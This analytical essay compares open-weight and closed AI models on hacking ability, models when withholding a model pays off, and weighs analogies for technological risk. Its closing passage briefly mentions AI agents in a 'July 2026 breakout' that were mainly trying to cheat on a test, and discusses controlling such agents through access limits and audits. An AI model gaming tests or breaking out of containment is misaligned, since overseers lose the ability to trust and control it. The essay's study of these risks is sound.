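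The lag in hacking skills seems longer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) matches each open model with the closed models that did about as well, then counts the months between their releases. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which AISI published in July 2026, compares models on 70 short tasks, some suited to a technical novice and others to an expert with ten years' experience. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind.

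AISI also tested the models on a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats this as weaker evidence, because it has few such networks and can't always tell why a model got stuck. Together, the two kinds of test give a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

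The open models were also cheaper, so attackers who wait for them save money. A long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either of the comparable Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking skills. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report the underlying scores in *The Epoch Brief*. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, also from April, scored 165, and the best closed models in October scored 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores are based on only a few tests.

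Much of the difference between this lag and AISI's shorter one comes from how they count. A lag measured just after a big open release will always look short, and Epoch AI counted back from October. Z.ai had published GLM-5.3's weights on 28 August, when models of similar ability were only four to six months old. No better open model had appeared by October, so the lag had grown by nearly two months.

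A lag measured in months is also hard to interpret without knowing how fast models are improving. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* describes a Lyptus Research study of the length of hacking tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a human would need. That length had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Open models were about 5.7 months behind closed ones, so closed models could handle tasks about twice as long. If the doubling time fell to three months and the lag stayed the same, closed models could handle tasks almost four times as long.

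### Why private tests give a longer lag

*How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong forum post analyzing 17 tests, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions are not freely available. It sets a series of target scores on each test, usually 5 percentage points apart, and measures the time between the first closed model reaching a target and the first open model reaching it. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview reached several targets in September 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 reached them in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months.

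The most likely reason for the difference is that public questions end up in training data, or that developers adjust their models until the scores improve. Either would make a model do better on the test than on similar tasks it has not seen. The analysis suggests that developers of open models do more of this. It also suggests, more speculatively, that these models are further behind on real work than even the private tests show, because the large closed companies have more varied data and more feedback from paying customers.

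However, some features of private testing exaggerate the lag. Testers often run Chinese open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and those companies' copies sometimes perform slightly worse. Testers also tend to test more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances of a lucky high score. A few of the private tests are also not fully private. OpenAI had access to part of one, which may have made closed models look better.

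| What the test covered | Lag | How the months are counted |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, October 2025 | 3 months | Average |
| General ability, May 2026 | 4 months | Average since January 2026 |
| General ability, public tests | 4 to 6 months | From the first closed model to reach a score to the first open one |
| General ability, private tests | 8 to 10 months | The same |
| Short hacking tasks, July 2026 | 4 to 5 months | Between the releases of models that did about equally well |
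| Attack on a simulated network, July 2026 | Almost 7 months | The same, for the best open model |
| Hacking skills, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Back from the date of the estimate |

All these figures describe gaps that open models have already closed. Defenders want to know when an open model will match today's best closed model, but nobody can measure that until it happens. If one closed model made an unusually large advance that took two years to copy, the usual estimates would leave it out until the two years were over. AISI gave a similar warning in July, saying that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps it had ever seen and that its results did not show whether open models would repeat them.

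### From Mythos Preview to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected defenders, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* values the programme at more than $100 million. Its purpose was to secure the world's most important software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic predicted in its announcement that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate" (quoted in Lambert (2026), *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*).

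Sixteen days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, another closed model. People who thought Anthropic had exaggerated pointed out that it matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests. Anthropic's restrictions alone were no longer keeping the capability scarce, though OpenAI could still monitor its customers and close their accounts, which it could not have done with an open release.

In June Anthropic released Mythos 5, which was modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 left the market on 12 June because of a US export-control order (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). They returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare. For those nineteen days, the order kept the models from defenders as well as attackers. It could have slowed foreign developers only by interrupting any attempts to train their own models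 on the outputs of Anthropic's.

In July the restrictions still seemed likely to last a good while. British and American government testers gave Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3, an overall score of 32.2 per cent for cyber capabilities, while the leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to Shen (2026) in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. One test, described in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), measured whether a model could build a working attack from a known software flaw. The leading models achieved the most serious result, which lets an attacker hijack the target, in an average of 20 of 41 samples, and Kimi K3 achieved it in none.

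Moonshot released the next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October and published its weights in November. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that it had matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks:

| Simulated network | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life, a small company | 3 complete attacks in 10 attempts | 2 in 10 |
| A harder version of Doing Life | 1 complete attack | None, though it came close |
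| Zero Energy, the hardest | None | None |

Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models, so "comparable" is the right word. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate of about 7 to 65 per cent, and two in ten with about 3 to 56 per cent.

Each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42. If failed attempts cost about as much, an attacker would spend roughly $140 per success. The networks had basic protections such as real-time antivirus, but Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos* notes they had no human defenders, no cloud services and no penalty for setting off an alarm. The results suggest the model threatens small, poorly defended organisations much more than a bank with its own security team.

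About five months passed between the release of Mythos 5 and the publication of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. Since Mythos 5 was only a modest improvement on Mythos Preview, the lag could also be measured from Mythos Preview in April, which gives seven months. Both figures are within AISI's earlier range, even though they follow one of the largest jumps in capability on record.

By then, closed models had advanced further. Two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, have completed the attack on Zero Energy that both Mythos 5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro failed to complete. Martin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027.

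### What Moonshot removed from the training data

Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro less dangerous before publishing it. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, still well above the previous model's 33 per cent.

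Without filtering, the score would have risen by 57.5 points from one model to the next. Filtering removed 9.5 of those points, about a sixth of the gain. The two models came out about three months apart, so at that pace filtering set the later model back by roughly two weeks. This estimate is crude because points near the top of a test are usually harder to gain. AISI's testers did not have to work around any other safeguards, since the model refused none of their tasks.

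Filtering training data probably does little against hacking, because finding a flaw in a program mostly requires understanding programs, which Moonshot's customers want a model to do. Dangerous biology may be easier to separate from useful knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) trained models without text related to biological threats. The models lost little of their other abilities, and 10,000 steps of further training on such text did not give them the missing knowledge. But they could still use that information when someone supplied it with a question, so filtering protects less against an attacker who already has the right documents.

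### What defenders did with the time

Defenders in Project Glasswing had about seven months with Mythos-level models before anyone could download one. The best measure of what they gained would be the number of flaws they fixed that Kimi K3.1 Pro could have found. The number of disclosed flaws is only a rough substitute, because it counts discoveries instead of repairs.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported a spike in disclosures of software flaws by early July and described this as a sign that AI was finding flaws on a large scale. In October, researchers disclosed so many critical flaws, including some in the programming platform GitLab, that people began calling the month "Black October". The Wall Street Journal reported that the specialists who respond to cyberattacks were under strain.

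Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks this strain "seems like the system working". He may be right, because attackers can no longer count on a flaw once a defender reports it, and most of these flaws would have existed even if nobody had looked for them. But a disclosure helps only people who install the fix. Aspen Digital had found earlier in the year that organisations were discovering flaws much faster than before but not fixing them any faster.

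An experiment by Epoch AI shows why slow repairs matter more than they used to. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser from fixes that had not yet reached users. Firefox has more than 200 million users, and each attack cost about $1,000. Lambert points out that to do harm, a criminal would still have to get people to visit a malicious website. Even so, a fix can now put users in more danger until they receive it, and a wave of disclosures leads to many such fixes.

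When defenders have a head start, finding flaws faster helps only up to the rate at which software companies can deliver repairs. Beyond that, the time would be better spent on automatic updates and on replacing equipment that can't be updated.

### Lambert's prediction

In early October, before the wave of disclosures, Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos's weights in April. He thought the leak would have led to more cyberattacks, but that it would have accelerated existing trends rather than suddenly changed the level of risk. His evidence was GLM-5.3, which he thought had reached Mythos's level. Its weights had been public for more than a month, and little seemed to have happened. He wrote that people who had warned of disaster had in effect made a prediction that anyone could now check.

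On 30 October, he partly retreated, saying that he still largely stood by the argument but was "nervous about it". He stressed that he was not a security expert and conceded that he should have said what he meant by "fine". He now expected an expensive and turbulent period in which the software industry had to learn to work differently, and he gave more credit to the safety researchers who had predicted that. He still thought others had exaggerated, such as the podcaster Rob Wiblin, who had said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got Mythos.

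Lambert's evidence was weaker than he thought. GLM-5.3 scored 5 points below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index of hacking skills, a gap as large as the one between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. The first open model that AISI found to match the Mythos family was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out after his second essay.

The other problem would remain even if the two models had been equal. Attackers who downloaded GLM-5.3 in September faced software that defenders had been repairing with better models since April. If little harm followed, those five months of repairs may have been the reason, so we can't conclude that the release would have been harmless without them.

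The harm that did occur is also hard to attribute. At the end of October, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record. The attackers had hijacked an AI tool that belonged to Binance. Ori Segal, a security executive, told The Jerusalem Post that nothing else in the attack had needed AI. Lambert himself doubts that cryptocurrency thefts are a good guide, because the industry has always had so many.

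### When withholding helps

Lambert and his critics disagree about how much damage an early release would have done, but the case for withholding a model also depends on whom it delays. Withholding delays criminals who can neither build nor steal an equivalent, but it also delays hospitals, small software companies and volunteers who maintain widely used programs, unless they are among the selected defenders. It hardly delays a foreign intelligence service that already has a similar model.

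A simple model shows how these effects combine. Suppose a company can release a new model to everyone today, or give it to selected defenders for *T* months and then release it. The result depends on five other quantities:

- *H* is the damage that attackers would do each month if all of them had the model and nobody had fixed anything.
- *R* is the rate at which flaws disappear once everyone has the model, as a share of those remaining each month.
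- *r* is the lower rate at which they disappear while only the selected defenders have it.
- *a* is the share of the threat that comes from attackers who have an equivalent model already.
- *B* is what everyone else loses each month by not having the model.

If the company releases the model at once, the damage starts at *H* a month and shrinks as people fix the flaws. Over time it adds up to *H*/*R*.

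If the company waits, a share e^(−*rT*) of the flaws is left when everyone gets the model, so the damage after that date is only (*H*/*R*)e^(−*rT*). During the wait, the attackers who already have an equivalent do damage of *aH*(1 − e^(−*rT*))/*r*. Subtracting both from *H*/*R*, and then subtracting the lost benefits, gives the net gain from withholding:

Net gain = *H*(1 − e^(−*rT*))(1/*R* − *a*/*r*) − *BT*

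The second bracket is positive only if *a* is smaller than *r*/*R*. If the selected defenders fix flaws 40 per cent as fast as everyone together would, withholding can help only when less than 40 per cent of the threat comes from attackers who already have the capability. Above 40 per cent, withholding does harm even if no benefits are lost, because it holds back a larger share of repairs than of attacks.

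The table shows what a six-month delay would achieve if *H* is 100, *B* is 10 and *R* is 0.25. The numbers are invented, and only the comparison between rows matters.

| Situation | *r* | *a* | Damage avoided | Benefits lost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable defenders, no attacker has an equivalent | 0.10 | 0 | 180 | 60 | +120 |
| Slow defenders, no attacker has an equivalent | 0.02 | 0 | 45 | 60 | −15 |
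| Capable defenders, a fifth of the threat has an equivalent | 0.10 | 0.2 | 90 | 60 | +30 |
| Capable defenders, half of the threat has an equivalent | 0.10 | 0.5 | −45 | 60 | −105 |

The choice of defenders therefore matters as much as the length of the delay. Project Glasswing resembles the first row if its members maintain most of the software that people depend on and can fix it quickly. The June withdrawal was closer to the second row, or worse, because nobody could use the two models to fix anything.

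In the first row, the best delay would be about fourteen months, after which too few flaws would remain to justify denying everyone else access. But a company acting alone can count on only four to seven months before someone publishes an equivalent. At that point every attacker can have one, so *a* rises to 1 and continued withholding no longer prevents any attacks. For the hacking skills that AISI tested, Mythos 5 reached that point in November.

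The model leaves out the important facts that programmers keep writing new flaws and that some devices will never receive a fix, however long the delay. It also leaves out attackers who save flaws for later, as a spy might do with one found during the delay.

The result is different when neither the selected defenders nor anyone else can make progress on repairing a danger. In that case *r* and *R* are equal and close to zero, and the net gain becomes (1 − *a*)*HT* − *BT*. The delay provides no lasting safety, but it prevents damage each month it lasts and is worth continuing as long as that damage is larger than the benefits lost. A model that could help a novice cause an epidemic may be close to this case, since vaccines and better ventilation take years. One company's restraint would stop being effective long before those defenses were ready, so a long enough delay would require every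 developer capable of building such a model to hold it back.

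## How other pictures of technological risk compare

A plan for every developer to hold back the same dangerous model looks more like an arms treaty than a locked box. People who worry about technology have many such comparisons, and each suggests a different response. The table compares the locked box with eight others. One is Bostrom's urn, from which inventors draw discoveries without knowing which will prove disastrous.

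| Picture | What spreads | Who acts | Can people reverse the harm? | Policy it favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box or jar | Whatever gets out | Whoever controls the lid | No | Keep it shut |
| Nuclear weapons | Weapons and the means to make them | States | They can dismantle weapons, but not undo a nuclear war | Control materials, inspect, deter |
| Arms race | Nothing, since each side builds its own | Rival states | Only if the rivals stop together | Go faster, or agree on limits |
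| Wave | A technology, almost everywhere | Nobody in particular | No | Prepare for it |
| Urn | Discoveries | Inventors | No | Steer research, watch everyone |
| Epidemic | Copies of a germ | The people who carry it, mostly without meaning to | They can end the outbreak, but not bring back the dead | Detect, isolate, vaccinate |
| Pollution | A harmful by-product | Producers who want something else | Often, but slowly | Limits, taxes, clean-up |
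| Invasive species | A breeding population | Whoever brings it in | Usually only at the start | Check arrivals, act on first sightings |
| Electricity | A useful technology | Companies and customers | Mostly, since accidents are local | Standards, liability, training |

The pictures differ most in who is responsible for the risk. Nobody causes a wave, so nobody in particular has a reason to stop. In an arms race, each side can blame the other. Pollution has an identifiable producer, and halving emissions often brings roughly half the benefit of ending them. Halving the release of a germ or a weed may not halve the harm, because even a small release can grow.

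Nuclear weapons, the arms race, the wave and electricity come up especially often in arguments about AI policy.

### Nuclear weapons

In 2023 leading AI scientists signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, proposed an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, suggested an AI regulator modeled on the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Klyman and Piliero begin with these examples but conclude that AI and nuclear technology are more different than alike.

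They accept that the comparison is right about the stakes, and that both technologies depend on scarce physical inputs. The United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's supply of computing power for AI. The two governments could therefore settle much between themselves, as Washington and Moscow once did.

The nuclear comparison is much less useful for understanding who wants the technology. A nuclear bomb has one use, and most governments have decided they can do without one. Companies in every industry want better AI. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable machine-learning models from companies in 2023 and two from governments. An AI treaty would mostly have to restrain people who don't work for the governments that sign it.

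AI is also much easier to pass on than nuclear weapons. Reactors, centrifuges and scientists are hard to move across a border unnoticed, and a country with a warhead still needs a missile or an aircraft to deliver it. Anyone with a model file can send it over the internet. This difference weakens the analogy most, because it undermines control of scarce inputs, the part of the analogy that works.

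AI also lacks nuclear technology's line between civil and military use. The United States pursues nuclear energy agreements with nearly 50 countries, under which its partners receive reactor fuel and agree not to enrich uranium themselves. The closest equivalent in AI is a hosted model, but the supplier has to judge every request separately, and a customer who dislikes depending on a foreign company can download an open-weight model instead.

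Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, defends comparing AI to nuclear technology. She reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and found that many of the works don't depend on the two technologies being alike.

Some of these works borrow concepts, as Hendrycks and colleagues did when they adapted mutual assured destruction to AI. Others look for mistakes to avoid. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put all dangerous nuclear work under an international body. The Soviet Union saw it as a way to preserve the American lead and refused. Boudreaux and colleagues infer from this that rivals will reject any AI agreement that locks in one country's advantage. Toby Ord points to the Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project. He thinks key ideas about AI would leak at a similar rate, so a leading project should not count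 on secrecy to give it a long lead in which to make its system safe.

Nuclear history can also make bold proposals, such as international control of the most advanced AI, seem less absurd. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that between 1944 and 1951 influential people seriously discussed giving up national control of the bomb, though this never happened.

Hatz makes a good case for studying nuclear history. She is less persuasive about the analogy's use in politics, where people usually mention the bomb to recommend a particular institution, and the differences between AI and nuclear weapons matter a great deal. The writers she reviewed repeatedly object that an atomic agency for AI would have to monitor fast-changing software, and that no event like Hiroshima has produced agreement about AI's danger. Her sample is probably also biased towards the analogy, because she included only works that used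 nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, and someone who thought the comparison worthless would have little reason to write one.

Klyman and Piliero would look elsewhere for models. The Outer Space Treaty, for example, makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space, which gives them a reason to supervise those companies. Klyman and Piliero also cite the 2015 pledge by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal commercial secrets by hacking. That example is less encouraging, because by 2018 American officials were saying that China had broken the pledge.

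### The arms race

American politicians often describe AI as a race against China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that this picture is now used to resist regulation at home and to reduce international agreements to statements of principle. Its examples include Senator Ted Cruz, who announced a 2025 hearing on "Winning the AI Race" by saying that America should out-innovate China and "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

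The history of arms races supports talks with Beijing as much as it supports Cruz's conclusion. The United States and the Soviet Union competed for decades, but they also signed treaties that limited their missiles and warheads.

Hatz finds that scholars mostly reject the term "arms race" for AI as a whole, because AI has so many uses besides weapons, though they think an arms race in military AI is possible. The more important objection, which Katja Grace made in *Time* in 2023, is that racing may not be in a country's interest even if its rival races.

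Suppose two countries are competing to build a powerful AI system. The winner gets 10 points, the loser gets none, and both lose 100 if there is a catastrophe. If both are careful or both rush, each has an even chance of winning. If only one rushes, it wins 80 per cent of the time. Each country that rushes makes a catastrophe more likely. The table shows one country's average result, using these invented numbers.

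| Chance of catastrophe added by each country that rushes | Rival careful, we are careful | Rival careful, we rush | Rival rushes, we are careful | Rival rushes, we rush |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.0 | 6.9 | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| 5% | 5.0 | 2.6 | −3.1 | −5.5 |

At a 1 per cent risk, each country does better by rushing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither rushed. This is the trap that people usually mean by an arms race. At a 5 per cent risk, each does better by being careful, even if its rival rushes. So whether a country should race depends heavily on how dangerous it thinks the technology is. People who call the competition an arms race have usually assumed that the risk is low enough to make rushing the better choice.

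Real competitors don't know these probabilities and may disagree about them. Stafford and colleagues, whose model Hatz describes, add that closely matched rivals are especially dangerous. They also find that spending on safety can increase the risk, because it encourages developers to release less mature systems sooner.

### The wave

Suleyman and Bhaskar's *The Coming Wave* describes technology as a wave, and its first chapter begins with flood myths. The image fits their claim that useful technologies spread almost regardless of what anyone wants, but it fits their programme for containment much less well, because nobody can monitor, limit or close down a wave.

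Historians of technology object that the picture confuses invention with use. David Edgerton argues in *The Shock of the Old* (2006) that histories organised around new inventions overlook the technologies people relied on. The German army invaded the Soviet Union in 1941 with hundreds of thousands of horses. The world burned far more coal in 2000 than in 1900, despite the arrival of oil, gas and nuclear power. Many inventions also fail, and others catch on in some countries but not in others.

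Suleyman and Bhaskar's picture of technology as a wave leaves out decisions not to build a technology, and anyone trying to contain one has to influence those decisions. Suleyman and Bhaskar could answer that a technology that spreads late still spreads. That is fair for some technologies, but it doesn't explain why Sweden, which had the engineers to build a nuclear bomb, chose not to.

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) think that this sense of inevitability is common in debates about AI. *The Stories We Govern By* compares three manifestos: one by people who fear extinction, one by the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants faster progress, and one by critics of AI's present harms. They argue that such stories treat AI's path as fixed, which narrows the choices governments consider. Their examples fit this only partly, because two of the three groups evidently believe that people can still change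 AI's path. Those who fear extinction want governments to halt or strictly regulate AI development, and the critics of present harms explicitly say that people can refuse harmful systems.

### Electricity

The computer scientist Andrew Ng popularised the phrase "AI is the new electricity". Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar comparison by calling AI a normal technology, meaning one that can transform society without escaping its control. Electricity changed nearly every industry, but factories gained little from it until their owners redesigned buildings and production lines, which took decades. Governments had time to write wiring codes, and people could learn from each fire or electrocution because none threatened everyone.

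Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, compares AI with nuclear technology, the Industrial Revolution and earlier generations of computing, and thinks all three comparisons are partly right. The nuclear comparison supports outside audits and export controls, while the industrial one supports retraining, insurance against lost wages and stronger competition policy. A government could adopt all of these, so accepting one comparison doesn't always rule out the policies that another supports.

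Makrehchi also argues that societies have eventually absorbed every great technological change, including printing and nuclear weapons, into new institutions. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a civilisation destroyed by its own technology would have left no historians to record it. Even without that problem, we can infer little about a fast change from a record of slow ones. Makrehchi himself thinks AI will be governable in its typical effects but might not be in its worst ones.

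His most useful contribution is a set of tests for whether AI is still behaving like an ordinary technology. They include whether AI systems begin to improve their own training without human oversight, whether harm grows faster than audits and incident reports can reduce it, and whether chips, energy and data still limit progress. Someone who compares AI to electricity can therefore say in advance what would change their mind. But by the time AI systems are clearly improving their own training without oversight, it might be too late for an ordinary response.

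### How an analogy becomes a policy

In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI, including a brain, a slave, an alien, a weapon, a pollutant and the new electricity. The list omits waves, urns, epidemics and invasive species, which are among the pictures that matter most for containment.

Maas thinks analogies can influence a technology from its invention to its first court cases. Engineers who thought of the electric car as a "computer on wheels" kept supporting it after General Motors cancelled the EV1. Analogies also affect which experts study a technology and which dangers politicians hear about. Campaigners against landmines and blinding lasers succeeded partly by stressing the terrible injuries these weapons cause, but the same approach has worked less well against "killer robots".

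Once politicians take up an issue, the analogy suggests which laws to use. If AI is seen as a product, for example, product safety law seems the obvious choice, although it may miss dangers that arise while a company is still developing a model. Courts rely on analogies even more, because judges often decide which older case a new one resembles. Artists who sued the makers of image generators described the generators as collage tools that store compressed copies of their work. Others compared them to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture, a comparison that would make copyright infringement much harder to prove.

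Analogies have also shaped the debate about releasing AI models. People who see AI research as open science think researchers should share their results. People who compare it to computer security argue that publishing a flaw helps defenders fix it. Maas warns that the security comparison may mislead, because society can't always patch its weaknesses the way a company patches software.

These cases make it plausible that analogies matter, but they don't show how much. The American military came to describe the internet as "cyberspace", a place to fight in like land, sea and air, and Maas thinks this contributed to the creation of US Cyber Command. But the growing number of attacks on computers was also a reason to create it. Experiments can separate the effect of an analogy from the effect of the events around it.

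### Do metaphors change what people choose?

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students a short report about rising crime in an imaginary city. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half read that it was a virus infecting the city. Both versions gave the same crime statistics. When asked what the city should do, 74 per cent of those who read about a beast favoured enforcement, such as more police and longer sentences, compared with 56 per cent of those who read about a virus. The rest favoured reforms such as better schools. Only 3 per cent said the metaphor had influenced them.

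In a second experiment, the two reports differed by only one word, "beast" or "virus", and the result was almost the same, at 71 and 54 per cent. Thinking of a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading the report made no difference. When the researchers moved the metaphor to the end, it no longer affected which information people wanted to see next. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that a metaphor works by shaping how people understand what they read after it. Their later paper, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, found an effect even among people who could not remember the metaphor.

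Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, could not reproduce the result. They ran four experiments, one in the Netherlands and three in the United States, and added a neutral version that called crime a problem, but the metaphor made no detectable difference in any of them. The first three had only about 250 participants each and could easily have missed a small effect, but the fourth had 1,026. In the fourth, average support for enforcement on a scale from 0 to 2 was 1.05 for the beast version, 1.09 for the virus version and 1.10 for the neutral version.

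In the first two experiments, support for enforcement rose after people read the report, whichever word it used. Steen and colleagues suggest that simply reading about crime caused the rise. But they asked about the country's ten largest cities before the report and about one troubled city after it, so the change of question may explain part of the increase.

The original researchers replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015), arguing that people's view of one of the answers, neighbourhood watch programmes, had changed. In 2011 people had seen these programmes as mildly about enforcement, but by 2014 they saw them as closer to social reform. The researchers reclassified that answer and combined data from Steen and colleagues' largest experiment with data from a new one. In the combined data, 34.0 per cent of the beast group and 29.6 per cent of the virus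 group chose enforcement. Under the old classification, more of the virus group had appeared to favour enforcement.

A result that reverses when researchers reclassify one answer is fragile, even if they have a good reason to reclassify it. Their next experiment is better evidence, because participants could choose only police patrols or school reform. Patrols were the choice of 61.0 per cent of the beast group and 53.4 per cent of the virus group. This gap of about 8 points was less than half the original gap. Republicans and Democrats in the same experiment differed by 22 points.

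The wider research also points to a small effect. *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) combined 91 studies with 34,783 participants. The overall effect was *d* = 0.11, where *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. With an effect of this size, a randomly chosen person who had read a metaphor would be more persuaded than one who had read a plain version about 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if metaphors had no effect.

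Metaphorical words alone had an effect of only *d* = 0.04. The effect was 0.22 when the whole message followed the logic of the comparison, as when a journalist covers an election entirely in terms of who is ahead. Brugman and colleagues found no reliable effect on what people intended to do. They left out the 2011 crime experiments, which had no neutral version, but included all four experiments by Steen and colleagues. An older review, *The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor: A Meta-Analysis*, also found a small effect on attitudes, with a correlation of 0.07.

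AI may differ from crime, since many people have weaker opinions about AI. *From tools to thieves* analysed 11,790 metaphors that Americans gave for AI, and found that the metaphors and the attitudes implied in them accounted for about a fifth of the variation in trust. People who called AI a thief trusted it less, but they may have chosen that word because they already distrusted it.

An experiment by Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, avoids that problem. In it, 815 Americans read several pages about AI and answered questions before and afterwards. Some read that nobody understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read that nobody understands the mechanisms behind them. The human-like wording had little or no effect on their views about losing control of AI, who is responsible for harm,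 or whether safety testing works.

A separate group read articles that warned of catastrophe, and their views did change substantially. One of the articles compared AI's power to that of nuclear weapons, but the articles also made arguments, so the comparison may not have caused any of the change. Hou and colleagues tested human-like language rather than metaphors of boxes, bombs or waves, and they note that repeated exposure over years might have an effect that a single session can't reveal.

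A politician who calls AI a Pandora's box probably won't change many minds with the phrase alone. Analogies may matter more in the law, where Maas finds them. By deciding that a chatbot is like a search engine, a judge may determine who is liable for its mistakes, even if the comparison persuades nobody else.

### Which picture fits which problem

More than one picture can apply to the same AI model, which can be a secret, the product of scarce materials, something that copies itself and an agent that makes plans.

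Bostrom's urn is a better picture of a secret than the jar is, provided we imagine several people drawing from it. A laboratory that thinks of its secret this way will ask who else is close to discovering it, as well as who might leak it.

The nuclear comparison is the best guide to technologies that depend on a scarce material. It fits the training of frontier models, though less well each year as algorithms improve, and it hardly applies to small models whose weights are already public.

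For something that copies itself, an epidemic is a much more useful comparison than a box, because it draws attention to the reproduction number instead of the first escape. If that number stays above one for long, an invasive species is a closer comparison. In 1935, officials in Queensland released cane toads to eat the beetles that were damaging sugar cane. The toads did little to the beetles and spread across northern Australia, where nobody now expects to get rid of them. A developer who publishes a model's weights for good reasons may end up in a similar position if the release ever leads to a model that can spread by itself.

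None of the pictures in the table fits an agent that plans. Germs and toads adapt, but they don't study the people trying to stop them. The fisherman's genie does, but it suggests a prisoner who longs to be free, whereas the agents in the July 2026 breakout were mainly trying to cheat on a test. A dishonest employee may be a better comparison. Employees need keys to do their work, and they can do useful work without being trustworthy. Employers respond by limiting each person's access, requiring a second signature for large payments and auditing the accounts. AI developers can do much the same. But an audit works only if the auditor can follow the accounts, and that becomes less likely as AI systems become more capable than the people checking them.
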